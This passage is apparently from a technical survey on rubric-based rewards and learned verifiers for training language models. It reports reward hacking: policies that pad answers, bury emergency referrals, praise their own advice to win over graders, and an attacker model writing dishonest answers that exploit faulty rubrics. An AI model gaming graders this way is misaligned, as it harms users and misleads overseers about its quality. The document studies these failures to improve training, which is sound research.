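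Rezaei and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the average update under the complete set of criteria and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the average update under the incomplete rubric. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\rVert^2}\;\sum_{k\ \text{missing}}|w_k|$$

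where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$. The error can be no larger than the total weight of the missing criteria, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the policy. This is a worst case. The proof uses the variance of the missing part of the reward, so an omitted criterion that every response meets anyway does no harm. An omission starts to matter when the policy begins to produce responses that differ on it, which may happen only late in training.

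Expert rubrics have gaps too. *RubricRobustness* tested the benchmarks HealthBench and WildBench by altering responses sentence by sentence. Scores fell sharply when sentences were negated, but irrelevant additions often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter. HealthBench has relatively few criteria that could detect padding, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76.1% of its criteria require something to be present and 22.5% require something to be absent.

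Adding more criteria does not reliably close these gaps. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compared original medical answers with versions that contained hallucinations. Prompts with longer rubrics produced fewer ties between the two versions. But when the scores differed, the original's win rate drifted towards chance (50%) as the number of criteria grew.

### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

A false requirement is worse than a missing one because it rewards the policy for wrong answers. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tests how often generated rubrics do this. Each of its 169 tasks pairs a small set of documents with a question that presses for a firm answer the documents don't support, so an honest response has to point out the problem. In some tasks, the evidence is too thin, the sources conflict, or other evidence undercuts the apparent support. In others, the question rests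 on a false premise, presupposes a claim that no document backs, or asks for a complete list where none is possible.

Each task has a certificate that states what an honest answer must acknowledge and which claims it must not make. The test then runs in four steps:

1. A generator model reads the question and the documents and writes a rubric worth 100 points. It doesn't see the certificate, and nothing in its instructions mentions unanswerable questions.
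2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, honest or not.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores this answer and a prepared honest answer against the rubric.
4. An oracle, again Claude Opus 5, decides whether the attacker's answer violates the certificate.

The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

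One task requires the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, stated to one decimal place and without hedging. The documents come from a 2022 review that found no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients, which is not enough to derive a probability. Claude Sonnet nevertheless wrote a rubric that gave 20 points for answering 0.0% on prevention, reasoning that no trials means zero probability. The rubric gave another 30 points for stating a number without hedging, with notes instructing the judge to withhold all 30 from a refusal. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

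The judge applied this rubric correctly, so the error lies in the criteria. This seems to be true of errors more generally. When Qin and colleagues replaced the judge with two other models on 60 cases, the final decision about exploitation never changed, though only 10 of those cases involved a dishonest answer.

They tested eleven generators on 150 of the tasks, and seven of those generators appear below. The 45 hard tasks were chosen because rubrics from at least two of three reference generators had failed on them, so failure rates on them are high by design.

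| Source of the rubric | Exploited, 150 tasks | Exploited, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Generic rubric that rewards decisive answers | not tested | 64% |
| Rubric written from the certificate | not tested | 0% |

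In the last row, where the rubric is faithful to the certificate, the attacker succeeded on none of the 45 tasks, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain its successes. However, the setup partly guarantees this result, because the oracle reads the same certificate.

Rubrics from seven of the eleven generators did worse than the generic rubric on the hard tasks. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria, such as "state the threshold", act as a roadmap for the attacker. Rubrics from Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 did better, so specific criteria do not always have this effect. Three Claude models wrote exploitable rubrics for 52% to 60% of the tasks with too little evidence, 16% to 24% of those with conflicting sources, and none of those with a false premise.

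Qin and colleagues reduced exploitation somewhat by adding a request to the generator's instructions that the rubric reward faithful handling of the evidence. On the hard tasks, the exploitation rate fell from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, and from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, before any correction for testing three models.

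### How stable the measured rates are

A model can write a sound rubric for a prompt on one attempt and an exploitable one on the next. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and for 27 tasks only some of the six were exploitable. Its average rate was 63.3%, compared with 71% on the first attempt. Some of this variation comes from the later steps, since repeating the test with unchanged rubrics reversed 3 of 22 decisions.

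This matters for training because the policy usually meets only one draw. Drawing several rubrics and choosing among them is therefore an obvious repair.

The choice of oracle changes the results even more. Qin and colleagues held fixed 45 rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, attack answers written by GPT-5.5, and the judge's scores, and changed only the oracle, the model that reads the certificates. Claude Opus 5 found 15 exploited rubrics (33.3%), GPT-5.6-sol found 34 (75.6%) and Gemini-3.8-flash found 30 (66.7%). The other two models flagged all 15 rubrics that Claude Opus 5 did, so they apparently applied a stricter standard.

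It's unclear which standard is right. A benchmark author had agreed with the Claude Opus oracle on 38 of 40 answers, but those were different answers. GPT-5.6-sol also rejected three of the prepared honest answers, and inspection showed that these did depart from their certificates or the documents. The "oracle" is a language model reading instructions, so it lacks the guarantee of a deterministic rule. The 8% to 26% range is best understood as the rate under one fairly lenient judge.

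The results also depend on the attacker, since an ordinary policy doesn't start out trying to deceive the judge. In a small test on 18 hard tasks, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each without seeing the rubric. Five tasks got no honest answers, but for the other 13, the generated rubric never gave its top score to a dishonest answer. Picking the highest-scoring answer led to a violation in 27.8% of tasks, compared with 44.4% for a random pick. Selecting among five answers with these rubrics therefore favoured honesty. Qin and colleagues did not train a policy, so the test doesn't show whether this holds under the much stronger selection of reinforcement learning.

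### Training on faulty criteria

Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on rubrics of different quality. They used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and held out 1,000 for testing. In the three rubric runs, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
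| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Access to a reference answer added 3.9 points. A rubric written without one did hardly better than a direct comparison with the reference answer. The model-written rubrics also matched the human-written ones, and their 1.1-point lead is too small to call them better. A reference answer mainly protects against missing and false requirements, because it supplies the facts. It helps less with weights, because it doesn't show which of its parts matter most.

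The reference answer apparently doesn't need to be excellent. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubricon* that HealthBench's human-written answers do not score highly on the benchmark's own criteria, and they treated those answers only as examples.

*C2* (2026) found that low-quality generated rubrics can also make a judge less accurate than it is without a rubric. The paper proposes a judge that can discard rubrics it classifies as misleading. In a test on 300 examples, this helped more as the share of bad rubrics rose. When 90% of the rubrics were good, one of the weaker models did slightly worse with the option to discard, perhaps because it discarded useful rubrics. The test measured the judge's accuracy and did not involve training a policy.

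Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into rubrics to see which hurt training most. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts with GRPO, three times for each version of the rubrics. LLMEval-Med tests open-ended medical answers, and MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.4 | 48.0 | 61.8 |
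| Original | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 | 56.2 | 62.0 |
| Vague criteria added | 43.7 | 55.6 | 62.1 |
| Half of the criteria removed | 43.2 | 54.8 | 61.9 |
| High and low points swapped | 8.4 | 42.6 | 61.8 |
| Sign of every criterion reversed | 4.3 | 38.2 | 61.2 |

Reversing the signs of the rubric points made the reward favor bad answers, and the HealthBench score fell from 23.4 to 4.3. MedQA scores barely moved, so the policy seems to have kept its medical knowledge while learning to write bad answers. Swapping high and low points was nearly as harmful, but this probably overstates the effect of ordinary weighting mistakes, because these rubrics include negative points for faults and a swap can end up rewarding those faults.

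Zhou and colleagues deleted half of the criteria at random, and 69% of the original gain on HealthBench remained. Because the deletions were random, a requirement removed from one prompt often remained in another, and the policy could still learn it. If a generator never writes a criterion against padding, no other prompt supplies the missing requirement. The experiment didn't test systematic omissions like this, so it doesn't show that incomplete rubrics are safe.

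### When a higher score means a worse answer

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes what looks like a systematic gap. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the medical part of *RubricHub* with the usual weighted sum of verdicts, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each prompt, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

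During training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Responses became about four times as long. The trained policy's reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. In another response, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Two judges that were not given a rubric preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons.

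This kind of damage is easy to miss because published work usually reports coverage. *RubricHub*, for example, reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained with its data scored 69.3 on HealthBench, higher than GPT-5. The score alone can't show whether the model's advice became clearer or just longer.

The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without saying anything about it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by 0.3. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point, so the effects of the deletion and the added test are no larger than noise.

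*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum rather than to the medical criteria. In a sum, a reminder to stay hydrated can earn as much credit as a correct decision about urgency and is much easier to produce. The paper proposes ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the response delays urgent care. The table compares ProRubric with other changes, with each result averaged over three runs.

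| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response length allowed | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing only how the verdicts were combined recovered 32% to 38% of the loss. But more than 60% of the loss remained under every method, so the table doesn't rule out the criteria as a cause. The training rubrics were missing requirements not to bury the main advice or recommend a needless test. ProRubric's failure clauses were meant to supply such prohibitions, yet removing them lowered the score by only 2.3 points, about as much as scores varied between runs.

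Wrong verdicts may explain some of the rest. On nearly half of the physician criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge accepted the trained policy's answer while the evaluation judge rejected it. Before training, the share was about a quarter.

The damage also depends on the subject. Under a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Medical criteria often reward merely mentioning an item, which raised the reward 32% as much as adding real substance did. In writing and science, a mere mention had no detectable effect on the reward. Appropriateness still fell in science because the reward increased for correct material that nobody had asked for.

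### Criteria that separate the best responses

A rubric can rank poor and average responses correctly and still fail to distinguish between the best ones. If two very good responses meet every criterion, they tie, and GRPO learns nothing from the difference between them. Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors matter most for training.

Their argument starts from the policy that best trades reward against distance from the initial policy. It multiplies the initial probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Suppose that the proxy and true rewards of the initial policy's responses are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let $g(u)$ be the true reward of a response whose proxy reward is $u$. The trained policy's average true reward is then

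$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

With $\beta=0.2$, the top tenth of proxy scores carries about 40% of the weight in this average, and the bottom tenth carries 0.4%. Confusing excellent responses with good ones therefore matters about 90 times as much as a similar mistake among the worst responses. The model assumes that the true reward fully determines the proxy reward, so it leaves out errors that give equally good responses different scores.

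The repair is to show the rubric writer two strong responses to the same prompt and ask for criteria that distinguish them. For a prompt about a patient with serious symptoms, two responses tied until the writer added a criterion that the response call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one response met it. In the full version, the writer scores 16 responses from various strong models with the current rubric, compares the top two, revises the rubric and repeats. This mainly adds missing requirements, though the writer can also reword, split or delete criteria.

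Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting rubrics. The middle column gives the share of response pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B that the rubric ranked in the same order as GPT-4.1, with ties counted as wrong.

| Responses shown to the rubric writer | Accuracy on strong responses | HealthBench after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 0.300 |
| One pair from a weaker model | 42.2% | 0.291 |
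| One pair from a stronger model | 45.8% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from a stronger model | 49.2% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs from various strong models | 47.9% | 0.351 |

Better examples produced better policies, and a pair from the weaker model didn't improve the HealthBench score. The last two rows don't fit the theory neatly, because the rubric with the highest accuracy on strong responses did not produce the best policy. In a longer run on medical prompts, the policy's win rate began to collapse after about 60 steps with the initial rubrics and after about 160 with the best ones, so improving the rubrics delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which may make the method look better than it is, although the results on HealthBench's physician-written criteria support the same conclusion.

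### Adding and pruning criteria

Tkachenko and colleagues use sample responses to remove criteria as well as to add them. For each criterion, they subtract the pass rate of a weak model's responses from that of a strong model's. If the strong model's responses pass 80% of the time and the weak model's 30%, the difference is 0.5. A negative difference suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing.

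Rubricon first draws five rubrics and keeps the one with the largest average gap. It then adds missing criteria in four ways. It borrows useful criteria from the four rejected rubrics and checks the rubric against each request in the prompt. It generates deliberately bad responses and turns any flaws that the rubric misses into criteria. It also writes a response that meets every criterion and has another model identify what that response still lacks. The last stage deletes criteria with a gap below −0.10 and those that an evasive or weak response could satisfy.

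Tkachenko and colleagues tested the rubrics on four benchmarks. They used the rubrics to rank responses from eight models, then measured the correlation between this ranking and the ranking from an expert-written rubric. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Stage (first round) | Correlation with expert rubrics | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
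| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Criteria borrowed from other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Requests in the prompt checked | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Bad responses used as probes | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Complete-looking responses used as probes | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Misleading criteria deleted | 0.408 | 26.7 |

The gains came from looking for flaws that the current rubric would miss and from deleting criteria. Choosing among drafts and rereading the prompt added almost nothing. A second round raised the correlation to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best earlier method. These rubrics still rank responses quite differently from the way experts do.

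The deletion stage can use the pass-rate gap to remove spurious criteria that favour weak models, but not those that match a strong model's style. If the strong model tends to write longer answers or use more headings, a criterion that rewards this habit has a positive gap and survives.

Tkachenko and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 500 others, using the physicians' criteria. The policy trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored 0.0315 higher (95% interval 0.021 to 0.043) than the one trained on rubrics from the best earlier method, a relative gain of 4.5%. The advantage held when two other models graded the same responses. The comparison did not include a policy trained on single drafts, so it does not show how much the extra stages help in training.

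### Revising criteria during training

All these methods finish the rubric before anyone has seen what the policy will learn to do in training. One known behavior is self-praise, in which the policy describes its own advice as the most relevant and the grader accepts this as true. A rubric writer is unlikely to forbid this for every prompt.

Rezaei and colleagues add criteria during training to address requirements that become relevant only once the policy has changed. Before each update, they pair eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini lists the differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover and turns the meaningful ones into new criteria. A further step removes duplicates. The original criteria stay in place, including any false ones.

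Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on everyday prompts and tested on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a standard model's. A second version of the score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training rubric | AlpacaEval win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Written by a model | 39.5 | 28.2 |
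| Written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Written by people, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| Written by people, plus criteria added during training | 55.0 | 30.4 |

Online revision raises the uncorrected win rate by 8.6 points over human rubrics alone. After correcting for length, the gain is 2.4 points, and a fixed list of general criteria does about as well. Without that list, fixed rubrics show no gain over the starting model on the corrected measure. The policies probably learned in large part to write longer answers, as the medical policies did in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

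Other tests support a smaller benefit. On a fixed set of expert questions with human-written criteria, a policy scored 39.2 when trained on similar questions with human rubrics and 41.5 when trained with added criteria. On GPQA-Diamond, which doesn't reward length because its questions have definite answers, the scores were 36.2 and 38.1.

*MetaRubric* (2026) revises the existing criteria and their weights during training, so it can also correct bad wording and wrong weights. In a run with Qwen3-4B, 4,727 of 10,448 criteria (45.2%) changed at least once. Freezing both the wording and the weights lowered the score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of the benchmark, by 3.17 points. Freezing the wording lowered that score more than freezing the weights did.

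## Errors in the learned verifier's verdicts

Even with a sound rubric, the reward can be wrong if the verifier misapplies it. How often this happens depends on how the verifier works, and at least as much on which responses it judges.

### How a verifier reaches a verdict

Most verifiers are general-purpose language models following a prompt, and they usually write reasoning before the verdict. Developers can also train a model specifically for judging. Some trained verifiers write their verdict as text in the same way, while others are classifiers that output a score, which a threshold turns into a yes or no. Gupta and Joshi report that simple patterns in a response fool verifiers that write text much more often than they fool classifiers.

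Training can make a small model about as accurate as a large one on a narrow task. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to decide whether a response's final answer matches an answer key. The smallest was right on 96.9% of test examples, compared with 96.4% for GPT-4o. On maths questions from datasets it had not trained on, its accuracy was 91.9% and GPT-4o's was 94.8%, so it seems to be somewhat less reliable on unfamiliar material.

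In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to verify rubrics by imitating a 32-billion-parameter model that judged every criterion in one pass. The smaller model's accuracy on 1,500 pairs of responses rose from 86.3% to 93.2%. The researchers kept only training examples in which the larger model's verdicts favoured the response that the dataset preferred. This filter is loose because the better response can score higher even when some verdicts are wrong.

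A reference answer makes judging much easier. For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response that at least two people had checked. They tested judges with and without the reference answer. Because half of the responses are correct, $J$ is twice the accuracy minus one.

| Verifier | Accuracy with the answer | Accuracy without it | $J$ with the answer | $J$ without it |
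|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 75.8% | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 77.3% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A verifier that isn't given the answer tends to solve the problem itself and compare results. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) reports that in 39.1% of the cases where a verifier rejected a correct response to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own solution.

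Open-ended prompts rarely come with a reference answer, but a criterion can supply part of one, as in the earlier example that names Ottawa.

### How often verdicts on fixed responses are wrong

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, tested verdicts on single criteria, which is the judgement that a rubric reward depends on. They took instructions and criteria from existing benchmarks, where people had written or checked the criteria, and had nine open models write the responses. Language models then produced the labels in three stages:

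1. Four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) served as base judges and checked each response against its whole checklist. Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same four judged each remaining criterion separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label. These 2,034 items form the Easy set.
3. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the base judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. If the two agreed, their verdict became the label. These 1,452 items form the Hard set, and Pan and colleagues discarded anything still in dispute.

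The benchmark keeps about a sixth of the 20,685 original criteria. It leaves out those that nobody disputed and those that the models couldn't settle, so a judge's error rate on the benchmark is not its error rate in training. The labels are also imperfect. Two people who labelled a random sample of 160 items agreed with the benchmark on 85.0%.

Pan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. It equals $(1+J)/2$, so 50% corresponds to $J=0$. They scored twelve judges, including these nine, on the Hard set.

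| Judge | Role in making the labels | Easy | Hard | $J$ on Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Set the Hard labels | not tested | 84.8% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | not tested | 83.0% | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 89.6% | 75.9% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | None | not tested | 72.3% | 0.45 |
| o3-mini | None | 87.2% | 70.2% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-235B | None | 89.9% | 63.9% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | Base judge | not tested | 63.1% | 0.26 |
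| GPT-4o | None | 84.4% | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Base judge | not tested | 55.7% | 0.11 |

The labelling method affects both ends of this range. It favoured o3, which helped set the labels it was tested on, and disadvantaged the base judges, because an item reached the Hard set only if they disagreed about it. On every item, at least one of them was therefore wrong, so their average accuracy at that stage could be at most 75%. But Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o had no part in the labelling and still scored 83.0% and 56.0%, so most of the spread seems to be real.

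All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are probably better. But developers often choose small verifiers to save money, and Qwen2.5-7B scored only 65.2% on the Easy set, which gives a $J$ of 0.30.

Some criteria are harder to judge than others. In a breakdown of four judges by type of criterion, three did worse than their own average on whether a response had the required format, though one of them by only 0.1 points. Three also did worse on whether it kept to a role, such as that of a painfully shy 11-year-old girl. A program could often check the format, but two people might reasonably disagree about whether a response kept to its role. Judges also have individual weaknesses. GPT-4o was right 61.3% of the time on whether items appeared in the required order, compared with 94.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

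### One criterion at a time

A verifier can judge the whole checklist in one pass or each criterion in a separate pass. Pan and colleagues compared both methods, with and without written reasoning, on a mix of Easy and Hard items.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole checklist, reasoning first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One criterion, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
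| One criterion, reasoning first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Judging criteria separately and reasoning first each added about 7 to 12 points, but the benefit of separate judgements is probably overstated because of how the Easy set was built. It contains items on which the base judges disagreed when they saw the whole checklist but agreed when they saw the criterion alone, and the verdict they agreed on became the label. GPT-4.1 was one of those judges. On the Hard items, where other models set the labels, separate judgements with reasoning gained 4.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 5.2 for Qwen. That is still a useful improvement, though it requires a separate call for every criterion.

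The method also affects how much judges differ in leniency. When three judges checked the same responses to another benchmark in one pass without reasoning, GPT-4o found 80% of the criteria met and GPT-5.1 found 55%. When the judges assessed each criterion separately and used reasoning, their scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

### Why verifiers tend to accept

The verifier that Dash and colleagues measured accepted unmet criteria more than twice as often as it rejected met ones. Results from VerifyBench-Hard, a harder companion to VerifyBench, also suggest that verifiers err toward acceptance. Yan and colleagues looked for responses on which five judges split three to two, then had people label a sample. Of the 1,000 responses they kept, 709 were wrong, so the judges that accepted the answer in these splits were usually mistaken. They also observed that larger models were more likely to accept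 wrong answers.

This imbalance makes accuracy misleading. A verifier that rejected every response would have 70.9% accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard but a $J$ of zero. GPT-4o's accuracy was 72.6%.

Verifiers probably lean towards acceptance because they accept a response by default unless they find a fault in it. Faults are harder to find in fluent, well-organised text. In the case studies by Zhou and colleagues, strong models often made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. Weak models contradicted themselves, and the verifier could detect the contradictions.

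Other learned verifiers are too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the maths reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The incorrect responses were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easy to spot. Yan and colleagues found that judges with an answer key also often rejected correct answers because a list's values were in a different order or a formula was not simplified.

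Verifier errors also depend on problem difficulty. According to Gupta and Joshi, verifiers in *Variation in Verification* rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. In GRPO, if one response in a group of 16 is correct and the verifier judges all of them correctly, the correct response gets an advantage of about +3.9. If the verifier wrongly rejects it, all 16 responses score zero and the policy learns nothing from the correct one.

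### Why adding judges helps so little

The estimate cited earlier, that nine judges are worth about two independent votes, comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers as judges. On three datasets, the judges chose an interpretation of short texts, for example whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each item in these datasets had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. On the fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses.

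| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The last column uses the formula for correlated votes given earlier. On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so five judges were worth 1.96 independent votes and nine were worth 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

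All the judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, so a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it seems.

Some of these shared errors might be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But when Kohli kept only the MNLI items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth just 2.67 votes. It was worth even fewer on RewardBench, which has definite labels.

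Choosing judges from different developers only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking for written reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.46. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy raised the panel's score on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Using the best judge alone would often have been better, but identifying it requires trusted labels.

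Kohli did not test rubric verdicts, where the correlations could differ. Pan and colleagues provide some evidence from 506 verdicts that people had labelled. When their four base judges agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. When the judges disagreed, a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time, while o3 alone was right 79.9% of the time. An extra judge seems to help most when it is more accurate than the others or makes different mistakes.

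### Drift as the policy improves

All these error rates are for a fixed set of responses, but the responses change as the policy learns. Zhou and colleagues measured how much this might matter by using 15 models both to write solutions and to judge them without an answer key. To keep the comparison fair, they measured the true negative rate (the share of wrong responses that a verifier rejects) only on problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once.

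On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. $J$ can't exceed the true negative rate, so it was at most 0.17 on Qwen3-32B's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may miss the same errors, but nearly all the verifiers generally rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when those came from stronger models.

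A developer who looks only at accepted responses could miss this. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses throughout training, while its true negative rate falls from 0.68 to 0.17 and the policy's accuracy rises from 40% to 80%. The share of accepted responses that are correct rises from 65% to 81%, which looks like an improvement. But $J$ falls from 0.58 to 0.07, so the verifier barely distinguishes the policy's remaining mistakes from its correct answers.

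A larger verifier may not fix these errors. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the models writing the solutions got stronger. On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers that were better at solving the problems were also better at judging solutions. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, which corresponds to a $J$ of 0.3.

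These results compare separate models, not one policy at different stages of training. A single run might change the policy less than the step from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-32B, but training also rewards whichever mistakes the verifier accepts, which could make the remaining errors harder to detect than those of a merely stronger model. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how often a policy comes to produce exploitable false positives that a fixed test would miss. They cite a case in which a model that scored individual reasoning steps became less accurate as reinforcement learning continued. Developers therefore need fresh labels on the policy's current responses to know whether an accuracy figure from before training still holds.

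### Does accuracy on fixed responses predict training value?

Yan and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems using GRPO with each of five verifiers. The two with the highest accuracy on VerifyBench, gpt-oss-20b (94.8%) and Qwen3-4B (92.0%), produced clear gains on maths tests. The other three were Qwen3-1.7B (81.1%), the rule-based checker Math-Verify (67.0%) and Llama-3.2-3B (61.0%). Yan and colleagues report that weak verifiers could make the policy worse. This supports using accuracy to rule out poor verifiers, but five verifiers spread over such a wide range are too few to show whether one with 95% accuracy trains a better policy than one with 92%.

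An overall score can also exaggerate the difference between two verifiers on a particular task. On the *xVerify* test set, Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model was right 97.5% of the time, while Math-Verify was right 65.9% of the time. On the maths questions alone, the figures were 96.4% and 86.7%. Most of the 32-point overall gap comes from other kinds of questions, such as multiple choice, which matter little to someone training a policy on maths.

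For open-ended instructions, a reward model that judges preferences more accurately can even train a worse policy. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares several sources of feedback for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In its checklist method, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores each response 25 times from 0 to 100 on every criterion, and the method averages the scores. If a program can check the criterion, the method also counts its result. Two specialised reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, agree with the preferences in RewardBench more often than the checklist scores do, but they trained policies that followed precise instructions less well than the checklist scores did.

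The table gives the share of IFEval prompts on which the policy followed every instruction. The lenient version allows minor formatting differences. InFoBench measures the share of requirements met on more open-ended instructions.

| Feedback used in training | IFEval, strict | IFEval, lenient | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 |
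| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 |
| Same judge, with checklist | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 |

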